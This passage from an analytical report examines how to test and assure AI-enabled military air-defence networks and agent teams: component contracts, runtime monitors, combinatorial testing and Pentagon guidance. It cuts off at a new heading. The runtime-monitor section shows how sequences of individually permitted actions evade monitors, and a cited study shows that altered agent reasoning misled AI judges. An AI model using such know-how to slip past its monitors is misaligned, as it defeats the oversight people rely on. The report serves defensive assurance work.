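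The second premise concerns conditions in service. Rain and heat can take a radar outside its tested conditions, but its crew can measure both. A conventional program can reject any number outside its permitted range. But a classifier's inputs may each be within the tested limits while their combination is new. Suppose the test recordings include low-flying aircraft, steeply descending aircraft and aircraft that don't reply to IFF, but no aircraft with all three traits. A check on each input separately would accept the data from a damaged transport aircraft coming in low and steep with a failed transponder.

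Testers can rarely cover every combination of inputs. If a classifier has six inputs and testers divide each into ten bands, there are a million combinations, and 50,000 recorded tracks can reach at most 5 per cent of them. Many of those combinations are impossible for any aircraft, but nobody has a list of the possible ones. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Defense Department approach. Its definition of assurance reflects this limit, covering a system only "while operating within its defined scope".

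For the third premise, engineers can list the messages that a radar and a conventional program exchange, although the list may omit something important, such as whether height is measured from sea level or the ground. An AI model also depends on the statistical properties of its data, which no message format records. If a new version of the fusion software smooths tracks more heavily, every field keeps its name and units, but the classifier receives tracks with gentler turns than those in its training data.

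Component tests cannot establish the fourth premise, which depends on the argument that connects the parts. Engineers can map the coverage of two radars and see whether there is a gap between them, but no similar calculation gives the accuracy of a classifier and a decision aid used together. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate reviews can miss a joint weakness. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot manoeuvre dangerously, and the robot passes both reviews.

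### Contracts between components

Engineers can make the second and third premises explicit with an assume-guarantee contract. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines one as a pair (A, G), where the assumption A describes how the component's surroundings should behave and the guarantee G describes what the component must ensure whenever they do. To connect two components, an engineer checks that the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption.

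Suppose the engagement chain at the port contains these two contracts, with invented numbers:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion service | At least two radars see the object | Position error below 100 metres |
| Classifier | Position error below 50 metres | It labels at most 1 per cent of friendly aircraft hostile |

An error below 100 metres isn't necessarily below 50, so the contracts don't match. An engineer who compares them will see this without running anything. If nobody does, the mismatch can stay hidden for months, because the fusion service's error is about 40 metres while three radars are working. It appears when one radar goes down for maintenance and the error rises to 80 metres.

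The fusion service is still within its specification, since two radars see the object and the error is below 100 metres. The classifier's software hasn't changed. But the classifier works out speed from successive positions, and if two positions four seconds apart are wrong by 80 metres in opposite directions, the apparent speed changes by 40 metres a second. The classifier's guarantee no longer holds, although no component has failed. It might now label 1.2 per cent of friendly aircraft hostile, or 15 per cent, and no test result shows which. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, calls such cases "functional insufficiencies". He works for a company that sells software-testing tools, but the term describes the problem well.

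To close the gap, the fusion supplier could commit to errors of no more than 50 metres, which might require a fourth radar. Alternatively, testers could rerun the classifier on tracks with errors of up to 100 metres. The classifier could also withhold its label when the track is poor, but it would need a finer measure of track quality than the data link's coarse rating.

A contract can also make a system look better than it is. In logic, "if A then G" is true whenever A is false, so a component satisfies its contract whenever the assumption about its surroundings is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned parts, uses this rule to define the probability that a system satisfies a contract. Suppose a classifier's contract is to label friendly aircraft correctly if their position error is at most 50 metres. If the error exceeds 50 metres for 40 per cent of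 the aircraft, and the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the others, it breaks its contract for 0.6 per cent of the total and satisfies it for 99.4 per cent. With perfect tracks, the same 1 per cent error rate would lower that to 99 per cent.

A test report should therefore also state how often the assumption held. If a share p of friendly aircraft breaks it, and nobody knows how the classifier treats them, the overall false-hostile rate could be as high as

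0.01 × (1 − p) + p

If the assumption fails for one aircraft in 20, this limit is 5.95 per cent, nearly six times the guaranteed rate. If it fails for one in 1,000, the limit is 1.1 per cent.

Even when the assumption always holds, a classifier's guarantee is weaker than a program's. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program obeys a rule on every permitted input, but the classifier's 1 per cent is an average over the aircraft in the test. Suppose 90 per cent of those aircraft were cruising, with a false-hostile rate of 0.5 per cent, and 10 per cent were descending, with a rate of 5.5 per cent, which gives the average of 1 per cent. Near an airfield where half the aircraft are descending, the same classifier would label 3 per cent of friendly aircraft hostile, even though every position error stayed below 50 metres. The contract's assumption therefore has to describe the mix of traffic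 as well as the quality of the tracks.

Contracts are hardest to write where components depend on each other. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) notes that designing contracts for circular reasoning is much harder than using a given set. Suppose a radar guarantees small errors only for objects it watches closely, and it closely watches only those the classifier marks as suspicious. The classifier guarantees reliable marks only if the radar's errors are small. Both components satisfy their contracts even if the errors are large and the marks are useless, so the two contracts together don't prove that the errors are small or the marks reliable. A condition like the one in the small-gain theorem can sometimes resolve the circularity, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) cites Kim, Arcak and Seshia's version for contracts.

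### Which properties compose

A property composes if engineers can work it out for the whole from the tested parts and their connections.

| Property | Does it compose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No launch into a forbidden zone | Yes, if every launcher enforces the zone | The limit holds whatever the launcher receives |
| Maximum rate of fire | Yes, by adding the launchers' limits | Each limit holds whatever the others do |
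| Maximum size of a steering command | Yes, if the last component enforces it | Nothing downstream can enlarge the command |
| Bounded gain | Yes, by multiplying the gains | Each gain covers every permitted input |
| Joint accuracy | Generally not | It depends on which cases each component gets wrong |
| Stability | Generally not | Connecting the parts can create a loop that neither contains |
| Timing under load | Generally not | The parts compete for shared resources |

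The properties in the first four rows hold for every permitted input, so they hold whatever the neighbouring components do. They still depend on other conditions. For example, if jamming shifts a launcher's satellite navigation by five kilometres, the zone it enforces may shift by the same distance. Limits can also add up to more than a commander wanted. Four launchers that are each limited to firing twice a minute can together fire eight times a minute. A battery that never fires would satisfy every hard limit, so meeting these limits is evidence of safety but not of effectiveness.

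Separate accuracy tests of two components give only a range for how often both are right. Suppose a classifier is right in 95 per cent of cases and a decision aid picks the right weapon in 95 per cent. Both are right in between 90 per cent of cases, if their errors never coincide, and 95 per cent, if they always do. The separate tests do not show where in this range the pair falls. The range also depends on the decision aid staying 95 per cent accurate when its labels come from the classifier instead of from testers.

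Stable components can form an unstable system, as the pair with gains of 0.9 and 1.2 did when connected in a loop.

A component that is fast when tested alone may be slow when it shares a computer with others. Suppose several services send messages through one computer that can handle 100 a second. The standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and handling times gives an average delay of 1/(100 − a) seconds, where a is the number of messages arriving per second. If each service sends 30 messages a second, a test of any one alone would show a delay of 14 milliseconds. The delay rises to 25 milliseconds with two services running and 100 with three. A fourth would bring the total to 120 messages a second, and the backlog would grow without limit.

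### What changes with AI agents

According to Richard and colleagues, AI agents weaken eight assumptions behind established test methods. Testers assume they can bound what a system may do and specify its inputs, that the set of connected tools and platforms is fixed, and that repeated trials come from a stable process. They also assume that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, that the system's objective stays the same, that the behaviour of tested parts predicts the behaviour of the whole, and that a person can supervise the result.

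The assumption about connections corresponds to the third premise. A test can certify one configuration of an agent, but the agent can gain new tools afterwards, and some software frameworks let new subagents join as the system develops. The certificate then covers only part of the system in use. Security testers have the same problem, because a list of interfaces drawn up during design doesn't include all the ways an enemy could reach the agent later.

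The composability assumption is that an agent's tested behaviour remains a reliable guide once other agents surround it, and that engineers can reason about the whole from the parts and their specified interactions. Neither holds when agents write their own messages to one another as the system runs, because the engineer can't state A, the contract's assumptions, in a form that can be checked. "The planner's instructions will be clear" is a reasonable hope, but nobody can check it the way they can check a 50-metre limit on position error.

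Human staffs also talk in ordinary sentences, and armed forces trust them in war. But armies certify a headquarters by running exercises for the whole staff, not by examining each officer alone, and the officers have already spent years learning what words such as "confirmed" mean in their service. The comparison suggests that teams of agents need to be tested together, not only separately.

Test results can go out of date even for an agent that works alone. The usual remedy is to freeze the software, record its version and repeat the tests after any change, but this misses changes in the agent's memory. Freezing the memory too would keep the results valid, but an agent that tracks activity at sea from one watch to the next would then lose the ability the navy bought it for.

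Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen twin of the agent in its certified state and regularly giving it a sample of the live inputs. If the two make the same recommendation in 98 per cent of cases in the first week but 85 per cent in the sixth, the original test results have become a poor guide to the fielded agent, even if its version number hasn't changed. The comparison can't show which is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something true about local shipping. Richard and colleagues also suggest setting conditions under which evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

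They think that four narrower claims are recoverable, provided that the methods mature:

- An agent is fit for one role within a declared envelope. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers declare the weather, road types and speeds that a vehicle can handle. An enemy has every reason to create conditions outside the envelope, so it will be harder to declare one for war.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe course of action even when the final answer looks acceptable. Much of this work relies on AI models as judges, and an agent can mislead them. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.
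- A program can check critical actions against precise rules before the agent carries them out. Some researchers write these rules as contracts that the agent must satisfy with at least a stated probability.
- Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs, by repeating a task from the same starting state.

Many of these methods exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The documents in the study also contain little about informal practice on test ranges. Richard and colleagues didn't assess how to recover the eighth assumption, effective human supervision, which the Pentagon's promises about Agent Network rely on. Without experiments, their case is strongest where the reasoning is simplest, including for interfaces and memory. An agent that writes its own messages and changes its own memory plainly differs from the one testers examined.

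### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked mechanism that watches a component in service and blocks or replaces outputs that break a stated limit. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a black-box controller flies an unmanned aircraft, and a monitor switches to a recovery controller when it detects that the aircraft is about to leave a safety envelope. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the recovery controller, which are simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, and not on the black box.

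Switching earlier leaves more room to stop but gives the black-box controller less space to operate. Suppose a drone must stay inside a square 500 metres wide, flies at 20 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone travels another 10 metres, so the monitor must switch at least 60 metres from the edge. With that margin, the black-box controller can use 58 per cent of the area. With a margin of 200 metres, it could use only 4 per cent.

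The US Air Force Research Laboratory has flown learned controllers behind such a mechanism, which aerospace engineers call run time assurance. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach neural networks to inspect a spacecraft in orbit. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), they tested the networks and the assurance system on drones. The demonstration is good evidence that engineers can build and fly such a system, but it is weak evidence about a system of systems because it involved no enemy and no other organisation's software.

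A related design for formation flying adds more layers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes an assurance module that checks the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft within a geographic boundary. A second monitor hands control to a safety pilot if the aircraft breaks preset limits or the pilot requests it. The crew can switch the assurance module off or adjust its settings, so any record of the configuration should include those settings. The second monitor relies on the aircraft's reported position. If every layer used the same faulty position source, none would detect the error. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA flight-test system for drones over cities that reduces this risk by running the assurance software independently of the unassured autopilot.

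These designs also need a safe action to fall back on. A drone can brake and hover, but an air-defence battery has no equivalent. If a monitor blocks a launch because the classification is doubtful, it could save an airliner, but it may also let a missile hit the port.

Monitors have particular trouble with harmful sequences of permitted actions. Suppose a monitor blocks any order that moves more than 20 per cent of a sector's interceptors out of the sector. During a night of raids, an agent moves out 15 per cent of the sector's remaining interceptors six times. Each order is within the limit, but the sector ends the night with 0.85⁶, or about 38 per cent, of its interceptors.

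Engineers could add a rule that no more than 30 per cent may leave a sector in 24 hours. The monitor would then have to keep a record of past orders. If two agents had separate monitors, each could still move 30 per cent. Richard and colleagues discuss rules like this, which check the order of actions across a whole run. Someone has to define the relevant events beforehand, so the rules catch only foreseen sequences.

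Some harm can't be detected by examining an action alone. In one hypothetical scenario, an agent proposes two transfers. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second moves the unit screening the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a monitor that permits reassignments will permit both. To block the second, it would need access to the plan of attack.

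Proofs about single decisions have the same gap. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, discusses neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Other researchers had verified about 50 safety properties of these networks, such as raising no alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but the paper still lists the cumulative effect of many decisions among the challenges.

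### How aviation approves systems piece by piece

Aviation appears to show that armed forces could certify a complex system from its parts. Modern airliners run many functions on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. One supplier may build the computing platform while others write the programs it hosts. DO-297, an industry guidance document from 2005, describes how to approve such a system in steps. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) quotes DO-297's definition of incremental acceptance as a "process for obtaining credit toward approval and certification". Once a manufacturer has shown that a platform meets its requirements, it can reuse that result when it adds programs.

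EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, explains when component tests can support claims about the whole. The platform's supplier must document its usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions that users must respect for the platform to keep its guaranteed characteristics. The usage domain serves the same purpose as the assumption in a contract. Each program's supplier shows that the program stays within the usage domain, and the integrator then verifies that the whole set of programs does, before the final step of integration into the aircraft.

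The platform must also provide robust partitioning, which isolates programs from one another even when hardware fails or a program contains a design error. Suppose the platform gives a navigation program 20 milliseconds in every 100, and a maintenance program 10. If the maintenance program hasn't finished after its 10 milliseconds, the platform stops it, so the navigation program's timing tests remain valid. Partitioning therefore makes timing a property that composes, unlike in the shared queue. DO-297 and its European equivalent call a system composable if integrating a new program doesn't invalidate any verified requirement of the programs already there.

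EASA says that authorising a platform doesn't by itself ensure that it is technically adequate for a particular system, and the company seeking approval must still show that it has integrated every component correctly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* shares EASA's concern that separately verified programs may not behave as intended once they run together. Matthews and VanderLeest point out that DO-297 predates multicore processors in avionics. Programs on different cores can compete for the same memory and slow each other down, so a reserved time slot is no longer enough to ensure predictable timing.

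The European guidance also makes an exception for functional coupling, where one program depends on what another computes. Partitioning prevents programs from disturbing each other's processor time and memory, but it doesn't check whether the data they exchange is correct. In an air-defence network, it would have stopped the recorder from slowing down the fusion software, but the classifier would still have received the tracks with 80-metre errors, on time and in the right format.

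An armed force could adopt some of this method. It could require every AI classifier to have a usage domain that states the largest acceptable track error and the expected mix of traffic, and refuse to connect any component that doesn't meet those conditions. One organisation would have to check the whole set, as an aircraft manufacturer does. The avionics method can't yet be applied to an agent that chooses its own sources and gains new tools in service, because nobody can write a complete list of conditions to check it against.

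## Testing the assembled system

An aircraft manufacturer can check a whole set of avionics programs because it has a complete list of them and controls every change. Nobody has that control over a coalition's air-defence network, and the network's accuracy, stability and timing depend on how its parts behave together. Testers therefore have to run the assembled network. There are far more possible configurations than they can test, so they have to choose a small sample and work out how much they can conclude from it.

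### Counting the configurations

Suppose a network has ten constituent systems, such as radars, gateways, fusion software and an AI classifier, and four versions of each are in service. Any version of one system can occur with any version of the others, so the number of configurations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

At one test an hour, day and night, testing each configuration once would take about 120 years. An eleventh system would quadruple the number of configurations. If each of the original ten systems could also run in a normal or a backup mode, there would be more than a billion configurations.

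A force can test only the configurations it uses if one organisation decides when every version changes. But if ten owners each update their system four times a year on their own schedules, the network changes about every nine days. Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, also doubts that testers can cover every combination of circumstances. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he expects there will always be cases in which AI systems behave in unanticipated ways, and he is particularly concerned about how different drones and uncrewed boats will work together.

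### Covering every pair of versions

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by assuming that most failures need only a few factors to coincide. As Lanus and colleagues describe it, testers list the factors, the values each can take, and the largest number of factors they expect to interact, called the strength. They then look for a small set of tests in which every combination of values for up to that many factors appears at least once.

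In the ten-system network, a test plan of strength two covers every combination of versions for every pair of systems. There are 45 pairs with 16 version combinations each, or 720 in all, and a single test of the whole network covers 45 of them, one for each pair. The plan needs at least 16 tests, because each test covers only one of a pair's 16 combinations.

A plan with 28 tests is easy to construct. A standard design called an orthogonal array covers every pair of versions for five systems in 16 tests. The other five systems follow the same pattern, so that system 6 always has the same version number as system 1, system 7 the same as system 2, and so on. These 16 tests cover every pair except those in which two matched systems have different version numbers. There are 12 such combinations of numbers, and each takes one more test, in which systems 1 to 5 all run one version and systems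 6 to 10 all run the other. The 28 tests cover all 720 pairs using about one in 37,000 of the possible configurations. Testers usually construct such plans with software, and the number of tests grows only slowly as they add systems.

The plan is not guaranteed to trigger failures that occur only when three particular versions are combined. There are 7,680 such combinations, and 28 tests can cover at most 3,360 of them, or 44 per cent. The earlier example of the overloaded processor, in which a recorder slowed the fusion software and so delayed the classifier's tracks, is this kind of failure. Covering every three-way combination would require at least 64 tests.

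The guarantee also assumes that a bad combination fails every time. Suppose one pair of versions makes an AI agent misread an instruction in only 10 per cent of runs. A plan that covers the pair once will probably miss the problem. Testers would have to run the pair 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Repeating the whole 28-run plan 29 times would take 812 runs.

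Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the assumption that failures involve only a few interacting factors for AI agents, and it may well be false. An agent's action can depend on its instructions, its memory, the tools it has gained and the last message from another agent, and a failure might need a particular combination of all four. Memory is also difficult to treat as a factor, because testers have to divide each factor into a few distinct values, and there is no obvious way to do that for an agent's memory.

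They still think the method is worth trying on teams of agents, with the wiring, the coordination rules and the choice of model as factors. A trial would run the same scenarios through each arrangement and compare the results with what tests of the individual agents predict. The difference would estimate how much of the team's performance comes from the assembly. They found that the assumption was least tested for these factors, so a small test plan of this kind could find problems but not rule them out.

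### How many clean trials are enough

Covering combinations is a way to look for failures. Showing that failures are rare takes a different calculation. Suppose an assembly fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance would be only 5 per cent when the failure rate is p, then a run of n clean trials lets testers say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

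n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one raid in 10,000 ends in a wrongful engagement takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one trial an hour, day and night, they would take almost three and a half years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, about the scale of Patriot's errors in Iraq, would take about three million trials without a failure.

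All of these trials have to test the same configuration. If the network changes every month, a team that runs one trial an hour can complete 720 between changes. If none fails, they show only that the failure rate is below about one in 240. The team can add the previous month's trials only if it can argue convincingly that the update didn't affect the result. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the CNAS audience that AI updates may come within "hours and days, not months and years". With daily updates, 24 trials without a failure would leave open a failure rate of nearly 12 per cent.

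The independence of the trials is also doubtful. Richard and colleagues note that each step an agent takes affects the next, and that dependent errors can make results look more precise than they are. As an extreme case, suppose an agent keeps its memory for sessions of 100 trials, and what it learns early in a session decides the outcome of all 100. The 30,000 trials then amount to only 300 independent ones, enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 100 but not that it is below one in 10,000. Clearing the memory before each trial would restore independence but, like freezing it, would mean testing an agent that nobody intends to use.

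### Designed experiments

Testers can search efficiently for a failure even if they can't prove that it is rare. In a designed experiment, they change several conditions at once according to a plan and use statistics to separate their effects.

Haugen and colleagues tried this on a simulated uncrewed vessel made by the Norwegian defence company Kongsberg. It had to find a vessel in distress, given a reported position. The researchers began with 12 factors, including wind, waves, visibility and camera settings. Sixteen runs indicated that six of these affected the result. They then tried five values of each of the six environmental factors, in 25 runs for each of two camera resolutions. The vessel missed its target once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution camera. By concentrating on suspicious areas, they found more conditions in which the search failed.

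Haugen and colleagues used 259 tests, whereas trying every combination at each stage would have taken 52,315. They report that the ordinary approach of starting from good conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures.

Running fewer combinations has a drawback, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a tester wants to know how jamming, heavy traffic and darkness affect a command post, and runs four of the eight possible combinations.

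| Run | Jamming | Traffic | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Light | Night | Pass |
| 2 | On | Light | Day | Pass |
| 3 | Off | Heavy | Day | Pass |
| 4 | On | Heavy | Night | Fail |

Suppose the post fails whenever jamming and heavy traffic coincide, by day or night. The four runs are consistent with this, but also with a failure caused by jamming at night or by heavy traffic at night. A commander who concluded that the post fails only at night might add staff to the night watch and leave the post just as vulnerable by day. A fifth run, with jamming and heavy traffic in daylight, would show that the failure also happens by day.

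Haugen and colleagues ran into a similar problem after choosing a test plan on the assumption that interactions among three or more factors were probably insignificant. In one troublesome area, the plan produced six failures in eight runs. When they ran all 64 combinations in that area, 40 failed, and they found that higher-order interactions did matter. The smaller plan had revealed the problem area and its approximate failure rate, but not the full pattern of failures.

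One of their findings is also hard to interpret. The low-resolution camera's single failure in the later tests persisted when the researchers shifted the factors by 0.08 per cent of their ranges, but disappeared at 0.16 per cent. They put the probability of failure in the surrounding area at about 1 per cent, a figure that seems to compare widths along a single axis. If the failure region is that narrow in all six directions, it fills less than a ten-billionth of the area, and a test would almost never land in it by chance. The region may be longer in some direction they didn't test, or the simulator may behave oddly at those values.

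The study covers one function of one vessel, and Haugen and colleagues consider the method suitable for systems that are not safety-critical. An air-defence network is safety-critical, but its testers could still use the method to decide where to look more closely.

### Injected faults

Some dangerous conditions are too rare to wait for, so testers create them. Suppose the port's fusion software splits one airliner in 10,000 into two tracks, and testers want to show that the classifier and its crew then wrongly declare fewer than 5 per cent of those airliners hostile. By the rule of three, they need 60 cases with no wrong declaration. They would have to observe about 600,000 airliners to see 60 natural splits, but they can create 60 split tracks in an afternoon.

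In fault injection, long used by builders of dependable computers, testers deliberately introduce a fault and observe how the system responds. This measures how often the system fails once the fault has occurred, so testers have to multiply the result by the fault's frequency to get the combined rate. If 5 per cent of split tracks lead to a hostile label and one airliner in 10,000 has its track split, the combined rate is five in a million. Testers have to get the fault's frequency from service records. If jamming makes splits a hundred times more common, the combined rate rises a hundredfold.

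Richard and colleagues propose injecting faults where one AI agent hands work to another. A tester could record a correct message from a clean run, alter it to imitate one of the 14 failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued, and see whether the next agent notices. The tester could also replay a message from an earlier failure, or vary its wording, to find out which handovers make a distortion worse. With five handovers and 14 kinds of failure, there are 70 single faults to inject and 2,415 possible pairs, not counting any repeat runs to allow for variation.

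They report no results from this method on teams of agents in command and control, but they cite some evidence from a related one. In a 2026 study, Mahavir Dabas and colleagues altered an agent's memory while keeping its surroundings and tools the same, and compared it with an agent that had no memory. The comparison showed that accumulated memory could change an agent's behaviour. This supports testing an agent with the kind of memory it would have after weeks of service, which a laboratory could produce by running the agent on recorded operations.

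Injecting faults tests the assembled system only against problems that somebody has already imagined. Before March 2003, Patriot's testers could have switched off a simulated aircraft's transponder. They would have been much less likely to test the safety rule about standby launchers together with an ambiguous spoken order, because the rule didn't exist until after the first accident.

### Exercises and simulations

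Exercises can reveal interactions that nobody has listed, if the crews are free to behave as they would in war. Armed forces often link live crews and equipment, people in simulators, and computer-generated aircraft in one exercise. A real battery can then defend itself against a simulated raid that would be too large or dangerous to fly with real aircraft.

This approach can work. When the Army tested new Patriot software in the mid-2000s, crews again fired on simulated friendly aircraft. A scripted exercise, in which everyone knows when the friendly aircraft will appear, would have hidden the problem.

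*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI agents. Testers should assemble all the agents and supporting systems as they will be used in service and let them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment, because failures between agents often take time to develop and spread. A single eight-hour test might reveal a problem that begins in the sixth hour of a raid, but a hundred one-hour tests would not. With a fixed test budget, longer tests mean fewer repetitions, and the rule of three accounts only for the number of repetitions, not their length.

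Crews are scarce too. Lanus and colleagues, using a satellite network as their example, note that the number of qualified mission controllers limits such tests. They suggest giving each crew several different scenarios, so that testers can separate the effect of the conditions from differences between crews. They would run most of the tests on components, which are cheap to test in simulation, and run fewer as the assembly grows and the tests become more realistic. They leave open whether testers can predict mission success from the cheap tests.

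Simulation allows many more tests than live exercises do, but it can show only the interactions that its builders put into it. In Haugen and colleagues' simulator, the wind and waves always came from directly ahead of the vessel, so no number of tests could have revealed a failure caused by waves from the side. A simulated air-defence network that gives every program its own processor can't reproduce the delay caused by the recorder. Engineers can improve simulators by comparing them with real operations, as Kongsberg did, but only for conditions that someone has observed.

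Wallin recounts that a dogfighting program developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The agency then installed it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Many of the new manoeuvres that had excited the researchers in simulation led the pilots to switch it off, ending the test. The simulation had modelled a fight between two aircraft but left out the person in the cockpit, whose reaction decided what the aircraft did. The failure was emergent by the tester's definition, since neither the program nor the pilot would have shown it alone.

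Combining simulated and live tests does not remove the limit. Suppose a team runs 30,000 simulated raids and 50 live ones, and none ends in a wrongful engagement. The simulated raids show that the simulated network fails less than once in 10,000 raids. By themselves, the live raids show only that the real network fails in less than about 6 per cent of raids. The lower figure applies to the real network only if the simulator represents it accurately enough, and 50 live raids are too few to reveal a difference that appears once in 1,000.

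### Evidence with an expiry date

Operational service is the only setting that includes the real enemy, the actual mix of traffic and all the neighbouring systems. Lanus and colleagues therefore extend the usual sequence of tests into operation and use what they learn there in the next round of development.

Monitors need a baseline to compare with an agent's behaviour in service. Testers can provide one by measuring how much the agent's behaviour varies between repeated runs. Richard and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which monitors with adjustable thresholds detected unusual behaviour sooner than monitors with fixed ones, but adjustable thresholds can also hide a slow decline.

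Suppose a network's rate of false alarms starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.2 points a week. A monitor that compares each week's rate with the average of the previous four weeks measures a difference of only 0.5 points. If its threshold is one point, it never flags the rise, even though the rate reaches 8 per cent after 30 weeks. A monitor that compares each week's rate with the original 2 per cent reaches the threshold in the fifth week. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a validated fixed reference alongside any adjustable one.

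Under the proposed expiry conditions for test evidence, an approval might lapse on a certain date, when the agent's behaviour moves outside its measured range, or when someone adds an agent to the team. In the last case, testing the new agent alone would not renew the approval, because the team has changed. Medical device regulators already use a related arrangement, in which they and the maker agree beforehand on a limited range of changes that don't need a new approval.

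Each condition needs a person responsible for acting on it. On the Gettysburg, where the sailors on watch didn't know that IFF was failing, an expiry rule could have helped only if it had required someone to tell them or to restrict the ship's permission to fire. Losing an approval in the middle of a war is also harmful, since a battery that stops firing leaves its port undefended. Shanahan suggested training people in combat units to test AI themselves, so that updates wouldn't always have to go back to a central test facility. These testers would know the local configuration better than the central staff, but they would have fewer trials and more pressure to approve.

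Pentagon procedure for weapons that shoot down drones already includes some of these ideas. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

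The same memo requires officials to reuse clearances and test results from other parts of the government for commanders who face the same threat. It also forbids the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicated work, but two bases facing the same drones can have different radars, data links and neighbouring batteries. Whether the services can review the system again depends on whether officials treat a new connection as a material change.

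### What official guidance requires

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has called for realistic testing that includes an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Scharre's team drafted the first version, which attributed such behaviour to the effect of complex operational environments on the weapon. That wording fits a weapon that malfunctions because of its surroundings better than it fits two systems that work properly alone but disrupt each other. The directive requires programmes to look for emergence but doesn't specify a method or an acceptable failure rate.

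The policy may change. A presidential memorandum published in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. In current practice, a person initiates them. This change would create a new system to test even if the software stayed the same, because the crew would have a different job. Results from exercises in which people started each engagement would be weak evidence of how well the same people interrupt an engagement that AI started.

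In April 2024, the Pentagon's AI office published guidance on testing how AI-enabled systems work once integrated. Richard and colleagues cite it on behaviour that nobody can trace to a particular component, so the office had recognised this problem before the Pentagon announced Agent Network. Richard and colleagues adopt the UK Ministry of Defence's 2026 account of test and evaluation, which involves collecting and analysing evidence about how systems behave, to improve them and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. This description applies to a single radar as well as a national network, so it doesn't specify which of them a programme has to test.

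The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test systems during development. It lists emergent behaviour, human-machine teaming and how far operators should trust a system among the areas where testing will be critical to avoid costly rework. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Its remedies include involving testers early and using mathematical proof alongside physical trials. The department left fuller treatment of generative AI, the technology behind language-model agents, to later editions.

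The guidebook also excludes AI that follows rules written by people. It treats such programs as ordinary software, with no unique challenge in carrying their specifications from component to system level. This may be true in the narrow sense that AI adds nothing to the usual difficulty of testing software. But a reader could conclude that this step is easy for rule-based automation, and the Patriot accidents are strong evidence that it isn't.

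Operational testing, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions, is the stage most likely to expose problems between systems and crews. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees this testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. The services still run their own tests, and the office independently judges whether those tests are adequate. Fewer staff would matter most for connections between systems that different services own, because each service's testers have less reason to examine the other service's side.

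## What one state can conclude from another's component tests

When two services of the same state connect their systems, the defence secretary can order them to test the connection together. Two states have no common superior who could order a joint test, and rivals have good reasons to hide their assembled systems from each other.

Suppose state A wants to reassure state B about an AI classifier that A's coastal air-defence batteries use. A hands over a test report in which the classifier labelled five of 50,000 harmless aircraft as hostile. A keeps everything else secret, including the fusion software, the crews' training and the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire. B's aircraft patrol near A's coast about 50 times a month.

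### The model itself

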